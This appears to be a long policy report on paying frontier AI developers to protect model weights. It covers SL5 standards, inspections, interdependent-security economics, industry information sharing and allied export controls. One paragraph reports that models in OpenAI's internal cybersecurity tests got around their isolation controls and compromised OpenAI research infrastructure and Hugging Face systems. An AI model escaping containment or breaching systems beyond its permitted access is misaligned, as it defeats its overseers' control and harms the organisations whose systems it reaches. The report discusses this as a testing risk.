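The cost of checking depends on which attacker the exercise is meant to imitate. For SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Imitating such an operation in full could cost more than $995 million, the best security budget for society in the invented example. A cheaper exercise is still useful, but passing it is weaker evidence of protection against a top intelligence service.

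Luck also affects the result. Suppose an exercise is as hard to withstand as a real attack, and a developer that has improved nothing faces a 30 per cent chance of theft. It would pass one exercise 70 per cent of the time. Nevo proposes four exercises a year, and if they were independent, the developer would pass all four about 24 per cent of the time. A developer that had cut its risk to 2.7 per cent would do so about 90 per cent of the time. Paying only for four passes would therefore reward nearly a quarter of the developers that had improved nothing and exclude about a tenth of those that had cut their risk.

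Developers can game a security exercise by preparing for a known date or by negotiating a scope that leaves out offices and suppliers. A large payment for passing also gives them a reason to hide the weaknesses that the exercise is largely meant to find. Officials could reduce this problem by tying part of the payment to how quickly a developer fixes what the testers find.

Testing with AI has its own risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Government testers using similar models would need strict limits on which systems the models could reach, and those limits would make the tests less realistic.

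### A secure data centre under each rule

A secure data centre is a hard case because it also adds computing capacity. Suppose one costs $10 billion:

- $6.9 billion for chips and servers with built-in protection against tampering, which adds $400 million to their price
- $2.5 billion for an ordinary building, power and cooling
- $600 million for shielded walls, entry controls and equipment for an isolated network.

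An ordinary centre with the same capacity would cost $9 billion, so security adds $1 billion. How much the developer could claim depends on the wording of the rule.

| What qualifies | Qualifying cost | Payment at 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Input rule: any spending on a secure facility | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Input rule: any item with a required security feature | $7.5 billion | $1.875 billion |
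| Input rule: items bought only for security | $600 million | $150 million |
| Practice rule: the extra cost of meeting a certified standard | $1 billion | $250 million |
| Result rule: surviving an attack exercise | None, because the payment is fixed | For example $250 million, or nothing after a failure |

Under the broadest input rule, the developer would receive $1.5 billion more than its security costs. The narrowest input rule leaves out the protection built into the chips, because the supplier does not charge for it separately. The practice rule gives the most accurate figure, but someone has to estimate what an ordinary centre would have cost. If the developer persuades officials that it would have cost $8.5 billion, the developer's payment rises by $125 million.

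None of the cost-based rules covers lost output. If isolation made the centre 5 per cent less productive, the developer would in effect lose $450 million of ordinary computing capacity but would have no invoice for it. Officials could include that loss in the fixed payment for a result if they could estimate it.

A government could combine the rules to limit the effect of any one rule's weaknesses. It might pay $50 million when officials approve the design, $100 million when assessors certify the finished centre and $100 million after a year of exercises. A developer short of cash would get some help early, but most of the money would depend on protection that works.

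### Draft standards for SL5

A payment for reaching SL5 would need a detailed standard, and in 2026 only an early draft exists. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March for the SL5 Task Force. The web version, updated in June, lists 43 controls in ten groups. These controls add to a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

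The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It calls for a network with no outside connections. Each group of machines on the network with direct access to protected weights must stay in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. People who work on the network must do so in shielded rooms with no wireless devices and generally no windows. The same requirements apply to remote offices, so a developer could not qualify by securing only its data centre.

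Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether long-distance connections can be made secure enough. If those connections can't be made secure enough, training a model across several sites may become impractical. Current commercial AI chips lack some of the required protections, and manufacturers would need years to add them.

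The draft isn't ready to be a condition for payment. A developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its facilities, so a company employee would be approving a claim worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the draft. They know what is practical, but their employers would have an interest in easy requirements if payment depended on meeting them. A government could still use the draft now to identify construction work that needs early funding.

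Official standards are further behind. NIST is developing sets of controls for AI systems, including model weights. In a draft outline for organisations using predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that a security failure would have a moderate impact, whereas SL5 addresses a far more serious threat. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST write voluntary standards specifically for frontier developers, with levels that correspond to SL4 and SL5. It is mainly about tampering with models rather than theft, but many of the same controls would help with both. Congress could make payment depend on meeting a standard that is otherwise voluntary.

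### Publishing findings without exposing defences

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 per cent tax credit that includes a publication rule. The rule would let outside researchers find mistakes, but published findings could also help thieves. The Treasury and the IRS could consult NIST and other agencies about who is eligible, but the proposal does not specify who would approve redactions.

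That decision matters because the developer has two reasons to redact heavily. It wants to keep information from thieves, which the public also wants, and from competitors, which defeats the purpose of publication. A tax official probably could not tell which reason explains a particular redaction. A small panel of government security specialists could, but it would then hold sensitive research from every developer.

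Much useful work is safe to publish because it doesn't depend on secrecy. A program with a mathematical proof of its security remains secure when attackers can read it, and the SL5 draft describes many defences without revealing any developer's layout. Site plans, alarm thresholds and lists of unfixed flaws should stay secret. A developer that finds a weakness affecting its competitors could warn them privately and publish after they have had time to fix it.

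Inspection results should also be only partly public. Officials could publish which systems an inspection covered, when it took place and whether the developer qualified, but not how the inspectors got in. Thieves can learn where to look from even a simple failure notice, so officials could delay it while the developer makes repairs, but only until a firm deadline.

### Who can inspect a frontier developer

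Assessing a developer's defences properly involves learning a good deal about how to defeat them. Tax officials can check invoices without learning much, but they can't judge the security itself. Private assessors have more of the necessary skills, but a developer that chooses and pays its assessor can look for a lenient one. An assessor that worked for several developers would also hold a record of all their weaknesses. To reduce these risks, the government could choose and pay the assessors, and use different ones for different developers.

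Intelligence agencies understand state attackers best and already employ people with security clearances, but developers may worry that officials will use what they see for other purposes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do with large banks and nuclear plants. Resident examiners could read documents on site instead of taking copies away, and they would notice changes between formal inspections. However, they might become too friendly with the company, so they would need to rotate.

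The SL5 draft shows why giving inspectors access could be awkward. Only people with the highest internal clearance may enter a company's most protected areas unescorted, in groups of at least two, and they must escort everyone else. An inspector without that clearance would see only what the company's escorts chose to show. Clearing inspectors would solve this but increase the number of people with unescorted access. If 30 employees had such access, clearing six inspectors would raise the total by a fifth.

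However, inspectors do not need access to the weights. For an attack exercise, the developer could protect a dummy file of the same size in exactly the same way and let the testers try to steal it. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the real weights had the same protection. A confidential channel for employees to report problems, which Mitch and colleagues include in their strictest model, would provide more information without giving any outsider access to the weights.

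OpenAI supports independent assessments and wants governments to require developers to secure their systems. These positions make inspections easier to introduce, though it is much harder for a company to let a government team choose its own targets than to agree to inspections in principle.

### Signs that a scheme is buying paperwork

Officials can start with the method Chen and colleagues used. If a developer's reported security spending jumps when the subsidy begins, while its general engineering or administrative costs fall by a similar amount, relabelling is a likely explanation. There are too few developers for a statistical study like the Chinese one, so auditors would have to review each company's accounts and ask about every large reclassification.

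Other warning signs come from comparing the paperwork with what happens inside the company:

- Developers keep passing certification, but testers keep getting in by the same routes.
- The number of people who can reach the weights, and the number of copies, stay the same after large claims for access controls.
- Developers hire many people to prepare claims while known flaws take as long to fix as before.
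- The list of qualifying measures stays the same for years, although attackers' methods have changed.
- Claims grow faster than the number of inspectors able to check them.
- Assessors never reject a claim, and no developer ever has to return money.

A clean record in the last case could mean that every developer deserved its payment. Officials could check by sending a second team, which hasn't seen the first team's findings, to inspect a few of the systems that passed.

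## Getting competing firms to cooperate

A breach at one AI developer can endanger the others, because they rent computers from the same few cloud companies, depend on the same chip suppliers, hire one another's engineers and use many of the same unpublished methods. A thief who breaks into one company can steal something that also belongs to another. A stolen model might help whoever holds it find flaws in other developers' defences. These links affect which firms a government should pay and how much good the money does.

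### How paying one firm can move another

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, used airlines to model how one firm's security depends on another's. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from an airline that screens nothing. Computers on a shared network have a similar problem.

In the two-firm version, each firm either invests in security at a cost c or does not.

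- A firm that doesn't invest has a probability p of suffering an attack that starts on its own premises and costs it L. Investing removes this risk completely.
- An unprotected firm passes an attack on to the other firm with probability q. The other firm's own investment does nothing to stop it.
- A second attack does no further damage, so a firm loses L at most once.

In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p is 20 per cent, q is 10 per cent, L is 1,000 and c is 185. The table gives each firm's expected cost, with the first firm's cost first.

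| | Second firm invests | Second firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| First firm invests | 185 and 185 | 285 and 200 |
| First firm does not | 200 and 285 | 280 and 280 |

If the second firm invests, the first does better to invest too, because its cost is then 185 instead of 200. If the second firm doesn't invest, the first does better not to, because investing would raise its cost from 280 to 285. So the firms can settle into both investing or neither investing. If neither is investing, each would save 95 if both invested, but neither wants to invest first.

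A subsidy of slightly more than 5 to the first firm solves this. With the subsidy, investing costs that firm less than the 280 it expects to lose if neither firm invests, so it invests even if the second does nothing. The second firm then expects to pay 185 if it invests and 200 if it doesn't, so it invests without a subsidy. The two firms' combined expected cost, including the part the subsidy covers, falls from 560 to 370.

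This works only if c lies between pL(1 − q), which is 180 here, and pL, which is 200. Below 180, both firms invest anyway. Above 200, a firm prefers not to invest even when the other does, so the government has to pay both. The range is narrower when the firms are less closely connected. If q were 1 per cent, it would run only from 198 to 200, and a small subsidy to one firm would almost never lead the other to invest. Nobody seems to have estimated q for AI developers.

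With more firms, the government may have to pay several to invest before the rest invest on their own. On a computer network where one infected machine can infect all the others, investing in protection is worth pL(1 − q)ᵏ to a firm when k other firms are unprotected. The next table applies this formula to five firms with the same p, q and L, but a lower investment cost of 150.

| Other firms still unprotected | Value of investing | Subsidy needed |
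|---|---|---|
| 4 | 131 | 19 |
| 3 | 146 | 4 |
| 2 | 162 | None |
| 1 | 180 | None |
| 0 | 200 | None |

If no firm has invested, the government can pay one firm 19 and a second firm 4, and the other three will then invest without payment. This costs 23, while offering all five firms 19 would cost about 94. The cheaper plan works only if the second firm believes the first will invest. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, showed that the smallest group of firms that can lead the rest to invest is also the cheapest.

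As the number of unprotected firms on a network grows, the value to each firm of investing in security falls towards zero. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it is easier to get enough of them to invest that the rest follow, but each also has suppliers and contractors that could let an attacker in.

Kunreuther and Heal also consider making a firm pay for the damage it passes on. In the two-firm example, a firm with that liability would invest as long as security cost less than 300. But proving where the damage came from is difficult. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, forensic investigators took months to identify and trace the bag that had held it. Tracing a leaked training method could be harder, because several laboratories may have known it.

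### When protection sends the thief next door

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the firms do. But a thief who can choose between firms may attack the less protected one. Suppose a thief will attack exactly one of two firms and picks at random if they are equally protected. The attack has a 30 per cent chance of success against an unprotected firm and a 10 per cent chance against a protected one. A theft costs the victim $10 billion and other people $30 billion, and protection costs each firm $2 billion.

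| Who protects | Expected cost to the firms | Chance of a theft | Expected loss to other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.5 billion each | 30% | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| One | $2 billion for the protected firm, $3 billion for the other | 30% | $9 billion | $14 billion |
| Both | $2.5 billion each | 10% | $3 billion | $8 billion |

Without a subsidy, neither firm protects itself. If the government pays one of them slightly more than $0.5 billion to protect itself, the thief targets the other, and the chance of a theft stays at 30 per cent. The second firm's expected cost then doubles to $3 billion. Protection would reduce it to $2.5 billion, so the second firm will also protect itself if it can.

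Here too, the subsidy leads the second firm to invest in security, but by making it the target. Not counting the subsidy, both firms would end up with higher costs than they started with, so they might well lobby against the scheme even though it benefits the public. If the second firm is a start-up that can't raise $2 billion, only the first firm ends up protected, which is the worst of the three outcomes. A government that expects thieves to switch targets should therefore support the weaker firms first, or all of them at once.

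Companies that distil models can switch targets as easily as criminals can, since several models may suit their purpose. A foreign intelligence service has less need to choose between two developers, because it can attack both at once.

The thief also has to know which firm is weaker. Kunreuther and Heal mention research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have one, the device also protects owners who don't buy it, so too few people do. Hidden defences at an AI developer, such as decoy copies of the weights, could work the same way and would be good candidates for a subsidy. A public register of certified developers, as in RAND's model of industry certification, might do the opposite by showing thieves which firms had failed to qualify.

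### Weakest links and shared effort

Which firm to support also depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares cases where reliability depends on everyone's total effort with "weakest link" cases, where it depends on the least effort anyone makes. A subsidy that works in one case can fail in the other.

Suppose two developers would lose $900 million and $400 million from the same breach. Spending x million dollars on protection reduces the risk of the breach to 1/(x + 1), a simple version of the curve used for the invented developer. Acting alone, the first would spend $29 million and the second $19 million.

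- If total effort counts, the first developer spends $29 million and the second spends nothing, because it already has more protection than it would pay for itself. The best total for the two together is about $35 million.
- If the weakest link counts, both spend $19 million at most, because anything the first adds beyond that is wasted. The best amount for the two together is about $24.5 million each.

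If the government paid 38 per cent of the second developer's security costs, that developer would want about $24.5 million of protection. In the total-effort case, this would change nothing, because the first developer is already spending $29 million. In the weakest-link case, both developers would raise their spending to about $24.5 million. A subsidy to the first developer would instead raise security in the total-effort case and have no effect in the weakest-link case.

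Even $19 million each is the optimistic outcome for a weakest-link system, because neither firm gains by spending more than the other, so both could settle at any lower amount. When firms' costs differ, adding more firms makes the system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include one for which security is very expensive.

The security of a shared supplier depends mostly on the total effort of its customers. When one developer audits the supplier's software and reports a flaw, every other customer benefits from the repair. The developer with the most to lose will therefore do much of this work, and the others will free-ride. Public support should go to whoever can do the work most cheaply, which may be the supplier itself. However, if an attacker can get into the supplier with any customer's stolen password, security depends on the weakest link, which is the customer with the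 poorest protection.

Shared staff are closer to a weakest link. An engineer who has worked at three laboratories may know methods from all of them, and a foreign agent can wait until the engineer joins the one with the loosest vetting. Similar algorithmic secrets are the clearest example. If five laboratories have discovered the same technique, a thief only needs to steal it from the least careful one. Strict compartmentalisation at the other four protects their unique secrets but not the shared technique.

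Weights are different because each model is unique. But a state that would be satisfied with any frontier model can target the least secure company, so that company's security matters for weight theft too.

Liability rules should differ in the same way. In the total-effort case, Varian would make the firm that can reduce the risk most cheaply liable for the other firms' losses. In the weakest-link case, a court should set a standard of care and hold liable only the firms that fall below it. The safe harbour discussed earlier is much like this second rule, provided its standard is high enough.

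When security depends on the firms' total effort, voluntary commitments may also let a developer announce a small budget first and leave the rest of the work to the others. Varian proposes having the firm with the least to gain per dollar commit first, since the others would have made up for its low spending anyway.

### When shared warnings replace spending

Developers can cooperate more cheaply by warning each other about attacks. A laboratory that catches someone using a new trick can describe it to its rivals before they fall for it. Economists disagree about how such warnings affect the rivals' security budgets.

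*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents a model in which firms that share information spend less on security, because each gets part of its protection from the others. Security can still improve, since each dollar now buys more protection. But every firm would like to receive information without giving any, and if they all hold back, they lose the benefit. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result for firms that sell competing products. In its model, sharing and security investment reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more to larger firms and to those whose products are close substitutes.

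The invented developer from earlier sections shows how both things can happen. Without sharing, it spends $448 million and accepts a 5.5 per cent risk of theft. Suppose it and an identical rival agree to share everything they learn, and a quarter of each firm's spending then also protects the other. Each firm now needs to spend only $358 million to get $448 million worth of protection. Each saves $90 million, but the risk of theft is still 5.5 per cent, so other people gain nothing.

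Shared information might instead make each dollar of the firm's own security spending 25 per cent more productive. The firm then spends $410 million and the risk falls to 4.9 per cent. If security spending was a tenth as productive before sharing, the firm raises its budget from $732 million to $749 million and the risk falls from 17.3 to 15.5 per cent.

With this breach function, sharing information leads a firm to spend less on security when it can already buy good protection cheaply, and more when protection was barely worth the money. Warnings about foreign intelligence services are therefore more likely to increase security budgets than warnings about ordinary crime.

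Frontier developers are large and compete closely, and Gal-Or and Ghose expect sharing to be most valuable under those conditions. But customers can judge a leak of their own data much more easily than whether a developer's weights are safe from a foreign state, so the market may only weakly reward developers for protecting weights from theft. A government that pays for sharing would be wise to also require a minimum level of security, so that developers can't simply keep the money that sharing saves them.

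### What Sematech did to research budgets

Sematech, a research consortium, provides evidence of such replacement. Fourteen American chipmakers formed it in 1987 to improve manufacturing technology, with about $100 million a year from the federal government. Members might have spent more on research because the consortium committed them to projects that also helped their rivals, or less because they no longer had to duplicate one another's work.

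*High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared Sematech's members with other American chip companies and estimated that the consortium reduced its members' research spending by about 9 per cent, or roughly $300 million a year, three times the federal contribution. Firms chose whether to join, so some of the difference could have other causes, but the result fits the second explanation.

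Cooperation can reduce firms' security spending without making them less secure. If five developers would each have designed the same tamper-resistant chip, one joint design saves the cost of four others and may be better. But every site needs its own guards and network monitoring. A subsidised consortium for AI security should therefore concentrate on research and shared tools, and officials should check that members don't cut their everyday protection at the same time.

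### What AI developers already do together

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *AI Security Priorities* credits it with some coordination among leading companies but finds gaps in its membership, the depth of its security work and its day-to-day information sharing. When one laboratory discovers an attack, the others often don't learn of it until they are attacked the same way.

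The paper proposes a dedicated centre for sharing AI security information, like those that banks, energy companies and hospitals already have. It would collect reports of attacks and near misses, remove sensitive details and send out warnings. Warnings would need to go out faster than in most industries, because models change and a warning may be useless within months. The centre would itself be an attractive target for attackers.

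The SL5 Task Force brings together more than 50 people to work on security design rather than share warnings. They include decision-makers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. Besides its draft standard, the task force plans to prototype security measures for large groups of AI chips and propose joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the US defence research agency. Every developer can use a design that works, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for it, which makes this kind of work a good candidate for public money.

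*AI Security Priorities* also ranked options for what the field should do next. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the options at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Information sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states, and public-private partnerships ranked sixth. On cost-effectiveness, which took into account difficulty and work already under way, information sharing ranked sixth and partnerships were not in the top ten.

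So few people gave scores that small differences in rank mean little. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security and could gain from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this interest, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the results. The ranking is useful mainly as a sign that specialists consider sharing important and fairly practical, while partnerships look harder to organise.

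The argument for partnerships is about time as well as money. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. The paper therefore recommends long contracts and funding that can survive a change of president. Its estimate for SL5 is slower than the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

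### Competition law and threat information

Competitors that meet to discuss security could also end up discussing prices or release dates, so antitrust law makes companies cautious about cooperating. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses this by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

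The law's permanent authority expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since extended it only for short periods because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any longer renewal without a free speech provision. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The latest extension ran to 11 December 2026. On 8 December, House members introduced a bill to extend the law again as part of a measure funding the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so a longer renewal may become easier.

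Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much. The uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This matters for AI because most of its sharing arrangements are new. Daniel thinks the law's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add distillation attacks.

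AI developers have reason to cooperate against distillation, because a customer banned by one developer can open accounts with another. A bipartisan House bill from October 2026, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes campaigns that use hundreds of throwaway or resold accounts to send thousands or even millions of prompts. A single developer may see only a small part of such a campaign. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, since many developers of open models legitimately learn from one another's systems.

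The bill would also set up a roundtable of officials and AI companies, but the roundtable would address the use of AI to defend critical infrastructure, not the developers' own security. Neither part offers developers any money. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

Legal protection for sharing warnings may not extend to deeper cooperation. If all the leading developers agreed to slow their research for the sake of security, courts could treat this as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. AI developers could likewise refuse to work with suppliers or partners that fail a common standard, though a joint refusal to deal can also break antitrust law. Developers would probably need explicit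 approval from Congress or the antitrust authorities before trying either.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Companies that notify the authorities of a joint research project face only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case over it.

### Incentives that reward joint work

The simplest incentive is a higher tax credit for shared projects. The US research credit already includes a small one. A company can normally count 65 per cent of what it pays outside contractors for research, but 75 per cent of what it pays a qualifying research consortium. Most companies using the main version of the credit receive an effective rate of 10 per cent, so using a consortium raises their benefit from 6.5 to 7.5 cents per dollar spent, which is unlikely to change many decisions.

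Energy research gets much better treatment. Companies can claim 20 per cent of everything they pay to an energy research consortium, with no baseline. At least five unrelated parties must fund the consortium, and none may provide more than half of its money. Congress could copy this rule for AI security. There may not be five frontier developers willing to join, but Congress could let cloud companies and chipmakers count towards the five.

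Requiring several contributors also makes free-riding harder. A security tool might, for example, cost $100 million to develop and be worth $40 million to each of five developers. No developer would build it alone, and an ordinary 25 per cent credit would still leave a cost of $75 million. Only a credit of more than 60 per cent would persuade one of them. If the government instead offers to pay $25 million on condition that all five contribute equally, each pays $15 million for something worth $40 million. A developer that stays out gets no tool, so it has a good reason to join.

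The weakness is that officials would be tempted to go ahead with four contributors if the fifth developer refused, and the fifth would know it. Restricting the finished tool to those who paid would remove the fifth developer's incentive to hold out, but a developer that still refused would be less secure, which is harmful if its security is already the weakest of the five.

The same problem affects information sharing. *AI Security Priorities* suggests charging membership fees, expecting contributions and making some benefits conditional on reporting incidents. The government could make its classified warnings conditional too, but withholding one from a developer could let attackers steal a method that its competitors also use. It would be better to give urgent warnings to every developer and withhold money from those that don't report.

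To protect secrets that several developers share, a government could pay a bonus only when every developer in the group passes an assessment. For example, each of five developers might receive $30 million for passing and another $20 million once all five had passed. The stronger firms would then have a reason to help the weakest. But one stubborn developer could cost the other four a total of $80 million, or demand a share of that money in return for cooperating, so the group payment should be smaller than the individual one.

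Higher incentive rates for joint work also give firms a reason to relabel other work as joint. Two developers could call an ordinary contract with a common supplier a shared project, or move existing research into a consortium that does little else. Auditors could ask which results the members received and whether more than one member used them.

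## Bringing in allied governments

A frontier developer may train a model in one country, run copies of it in several others, and employ researchers and buy chips in still others. A thief can target any of these places, so subsidizing security in one country may do little good if a site abroad is poorly protected.

Suppose the developer in the invented example keeps a second copy of its weights in an allied country, at a site where an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success. At home the developer has spent $448 million and accepts a 5.5 per cent risk. If a thief attacks both sites and the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

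1 − (1 − 0.055) × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 34 per cent

A domestic subsidy that raises spending at home by $548 million, to the $995 million that was best when there was only one site, lowers this to about 32 per cent. Spending the same $548 million on the foreign site would lower it to about 10 per cent.

Governments rarely spend subsidies abroad. The US research credit, for example, excludes research done in other countries, and a security credit that copied its rules would exclude security work done there. That would leave the host country to pay, and it may have good reasons not to.

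### Why smaller allies pay too little

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained those reasons in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), which was mainly about NATO. When one member of an alliance deters an attacker, the other members are safer whether or not they helped pay. Each government weighs the cost of more defence only against the benefit to its own country. The member with the most to lose therefore buys the most defence, and the smaller members free-ride, as firms do in Varian's total-effort case.

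The same thing can happen with shared work on AI security. Suppose a large and a small country both benefit from a programme that finds and fixes flaws in the equipment their data centres use. A theft would cost the large country $30 billion and the small one $10 billion. The risk of theft falls as their combined spending rises, along the same curve as before.

- Acting alone, the large country would spend $849 million.
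- Acting alone, the small country would spend $448 million. Since the large country already spends more than that, it spends nothing.
- The best total for the two together is $995 million.

The small country gets a quarter of the benefit and pays none of the cost. Real alliances are less extreme, but Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964 NATO's larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. Todd Sandler and other economists later found that this pattern weakened from the late 1960s. They argued that by then more of the spending benefited the country that paid for it, for example by giving it control of its own coast. Spending on a secure data centre also partly benefits the country that pays for it, because the host gets computing power and jobs as well as a small share of the alliance's safety.

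Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was for members to split the cost of each additional unit of defence in proportion to what each gains from it. In the example, the large country would pay 75 cents of every dollar and the small one 25 cents. Both would then want to spend $995 million.

The small country would still lose by signing. It would pay $249 million but reduce its expected loss by only $42 million, leaving it about $206 million worse off than if it had let its neighbour pay. The large country would gain $229 million, slightly more than it would need to compensate its ally. Instead of cash, it could offer access to chips or models, which could be worth far more than $206 million to an ally that badly wants them.

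A poorly secured foreign site is a somewhat different problem, because the large country's spending at home does not protect it. But the host government still considers mainly its own losses, so it will tend to ask for less security than the alliance would want.

### Chips in return for security

The most detailed attempt to trade access to chips for security was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025. BIS, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had already created a programme that let data centres abroad meet strict security requirements once and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The framework extended this bargain to most of the world.

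According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), some close allies could receive advanced chips without authorisation. Most other countries faced a cap on how many they could import, but companies that became "validated end users" could build data centres outside that cap. The framework also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

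The conditions for validated users are much more specific than anything in the US tax proposals. The text from BIS requires, among other things, that:

- data centres meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor confirms this every year
- weights sit on dedicated devices that hold no other organisation's data
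- server rooms have no windows, and guards patrol around the clock or can respond to an alarm within 15 minutes
- the company vets everyone who can enter the data centre unescorted, excludes anyone who has worked for the government of China or another arms-embargoed country, and runs a programme to detect disloyal staff.

The company also has to work out how much data each connection to the weights needs to send and cap it at that amount. If a connection's permitted rate would let the weights leak out within six months, users may reach the model only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a two-terabyte model, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 English words, a second, which a popular chatbot would easily exceed. RAND's SL4 includes similar limits but does not require companies to build them into hardware.

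The text gives "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high security rating as weights. This covers some algorithmic secrets, but mostly not those on laptops in a foreign office.

Companies that broke the conditions also faced a substantial penalty. BIS could revoke a company's validated status in one country or worldwide, which would end its easy access to chips there. The incentive was weaker in the closest allied countries, because data centres there could get chips without becoming validated users.

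Most of the rules would have applied from 15 May 2025, and the main security conditions from January 2026, according to the official text (BIS, 2025). No company had to comply, because on 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. Its complaints included the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status", the research company Kharon reports.

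The announcement did not complete the legal process of rescinding the framework, although people often describe the framework as rescinded. In a May 2026 decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the framework remained legally in effect although nobody enforced it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in the summer the agency still planned to formally rescind the old framework by the end of September.

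The framework is therefore a useful draft of what a government might ask for, but there is no evidence of how many foreign companies would have accepted the terms. It put Portugal in a lower tier than Britain, for example, and the reaction suggests that ranking allies in public harms relations with them.

### The AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

Two Trump administration programmes offer allies more support and, so far, ask for less in return. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, describes both. The think tank supports the programmes and wants to expand them.

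President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Companies form groups that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and applications. The government supports these groups with loans, diplomacy and faster export licences. The Commerce Department took proposals between April and June 2026.

Each package has to include security and cybersecurity measures. The administration's AI Action Plan adds that the department should support deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Neither phrase specifies how much protection is needed. A package with two-factor authentication and one with an isolated network could both count as including security measures, and the plan's wording depends on which standards officials approve.

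The export lenders behind the programme are the Export-Import Bank, which could still lend about $100 billion in September 2025, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which has an investment limit of $205 billion. But both also have to finance mines, power stations and other projects. The institute thinks the programme may get too little, and suggests reserving about $75 billion for it. With that much lending, even a small discount on loans for packages that met SL3 or SL4 could pay for a good deal of security.

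The State Department launched Pax Silica, an agreement among governments, in December 2025. More than 20 governments have signed its declaration, which affirms the importance of reliable AI supply chains. The signatories include Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, and Taiwan takes part without having signed. The agreement's main purpose is to stop hostile states from cutting off essential materials such as rare earths, and securing those materials does not protect model weights.

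The department wants $250 million from Congress for a Pax Silica fund, which would support mineral processing, infrastructure and manufacturing. That is about a quarter of the $995 million that would be best for a single developer in the invented example, so the fund could not pay for much AI security even if its purpose changed. Pax Silica may still be useful because its members already meet. Adding a security standard to an existing agreement is probably easier than negotiating a new agreement, although a group this large and varied might accept only a weak standard.

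### How well CoCom held

The closest historical precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. It operated from 1950 to 1994, when it had 17 members, and was not based on a treaty. All members had to agree on what to restrict, and each enforced the list under its own law.

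The United States first threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. A 1951 law allowed this, but presidents granted exceptions because the United States needed those countries as allies. Western European governments wanted more trade with the East than Washington did, and in 1954 they secured a much shorter list of restricted goods. In 1957 Britain stopped applying stricter limits to trade with China than to trade with the Soviet bloc, and most other members followed.

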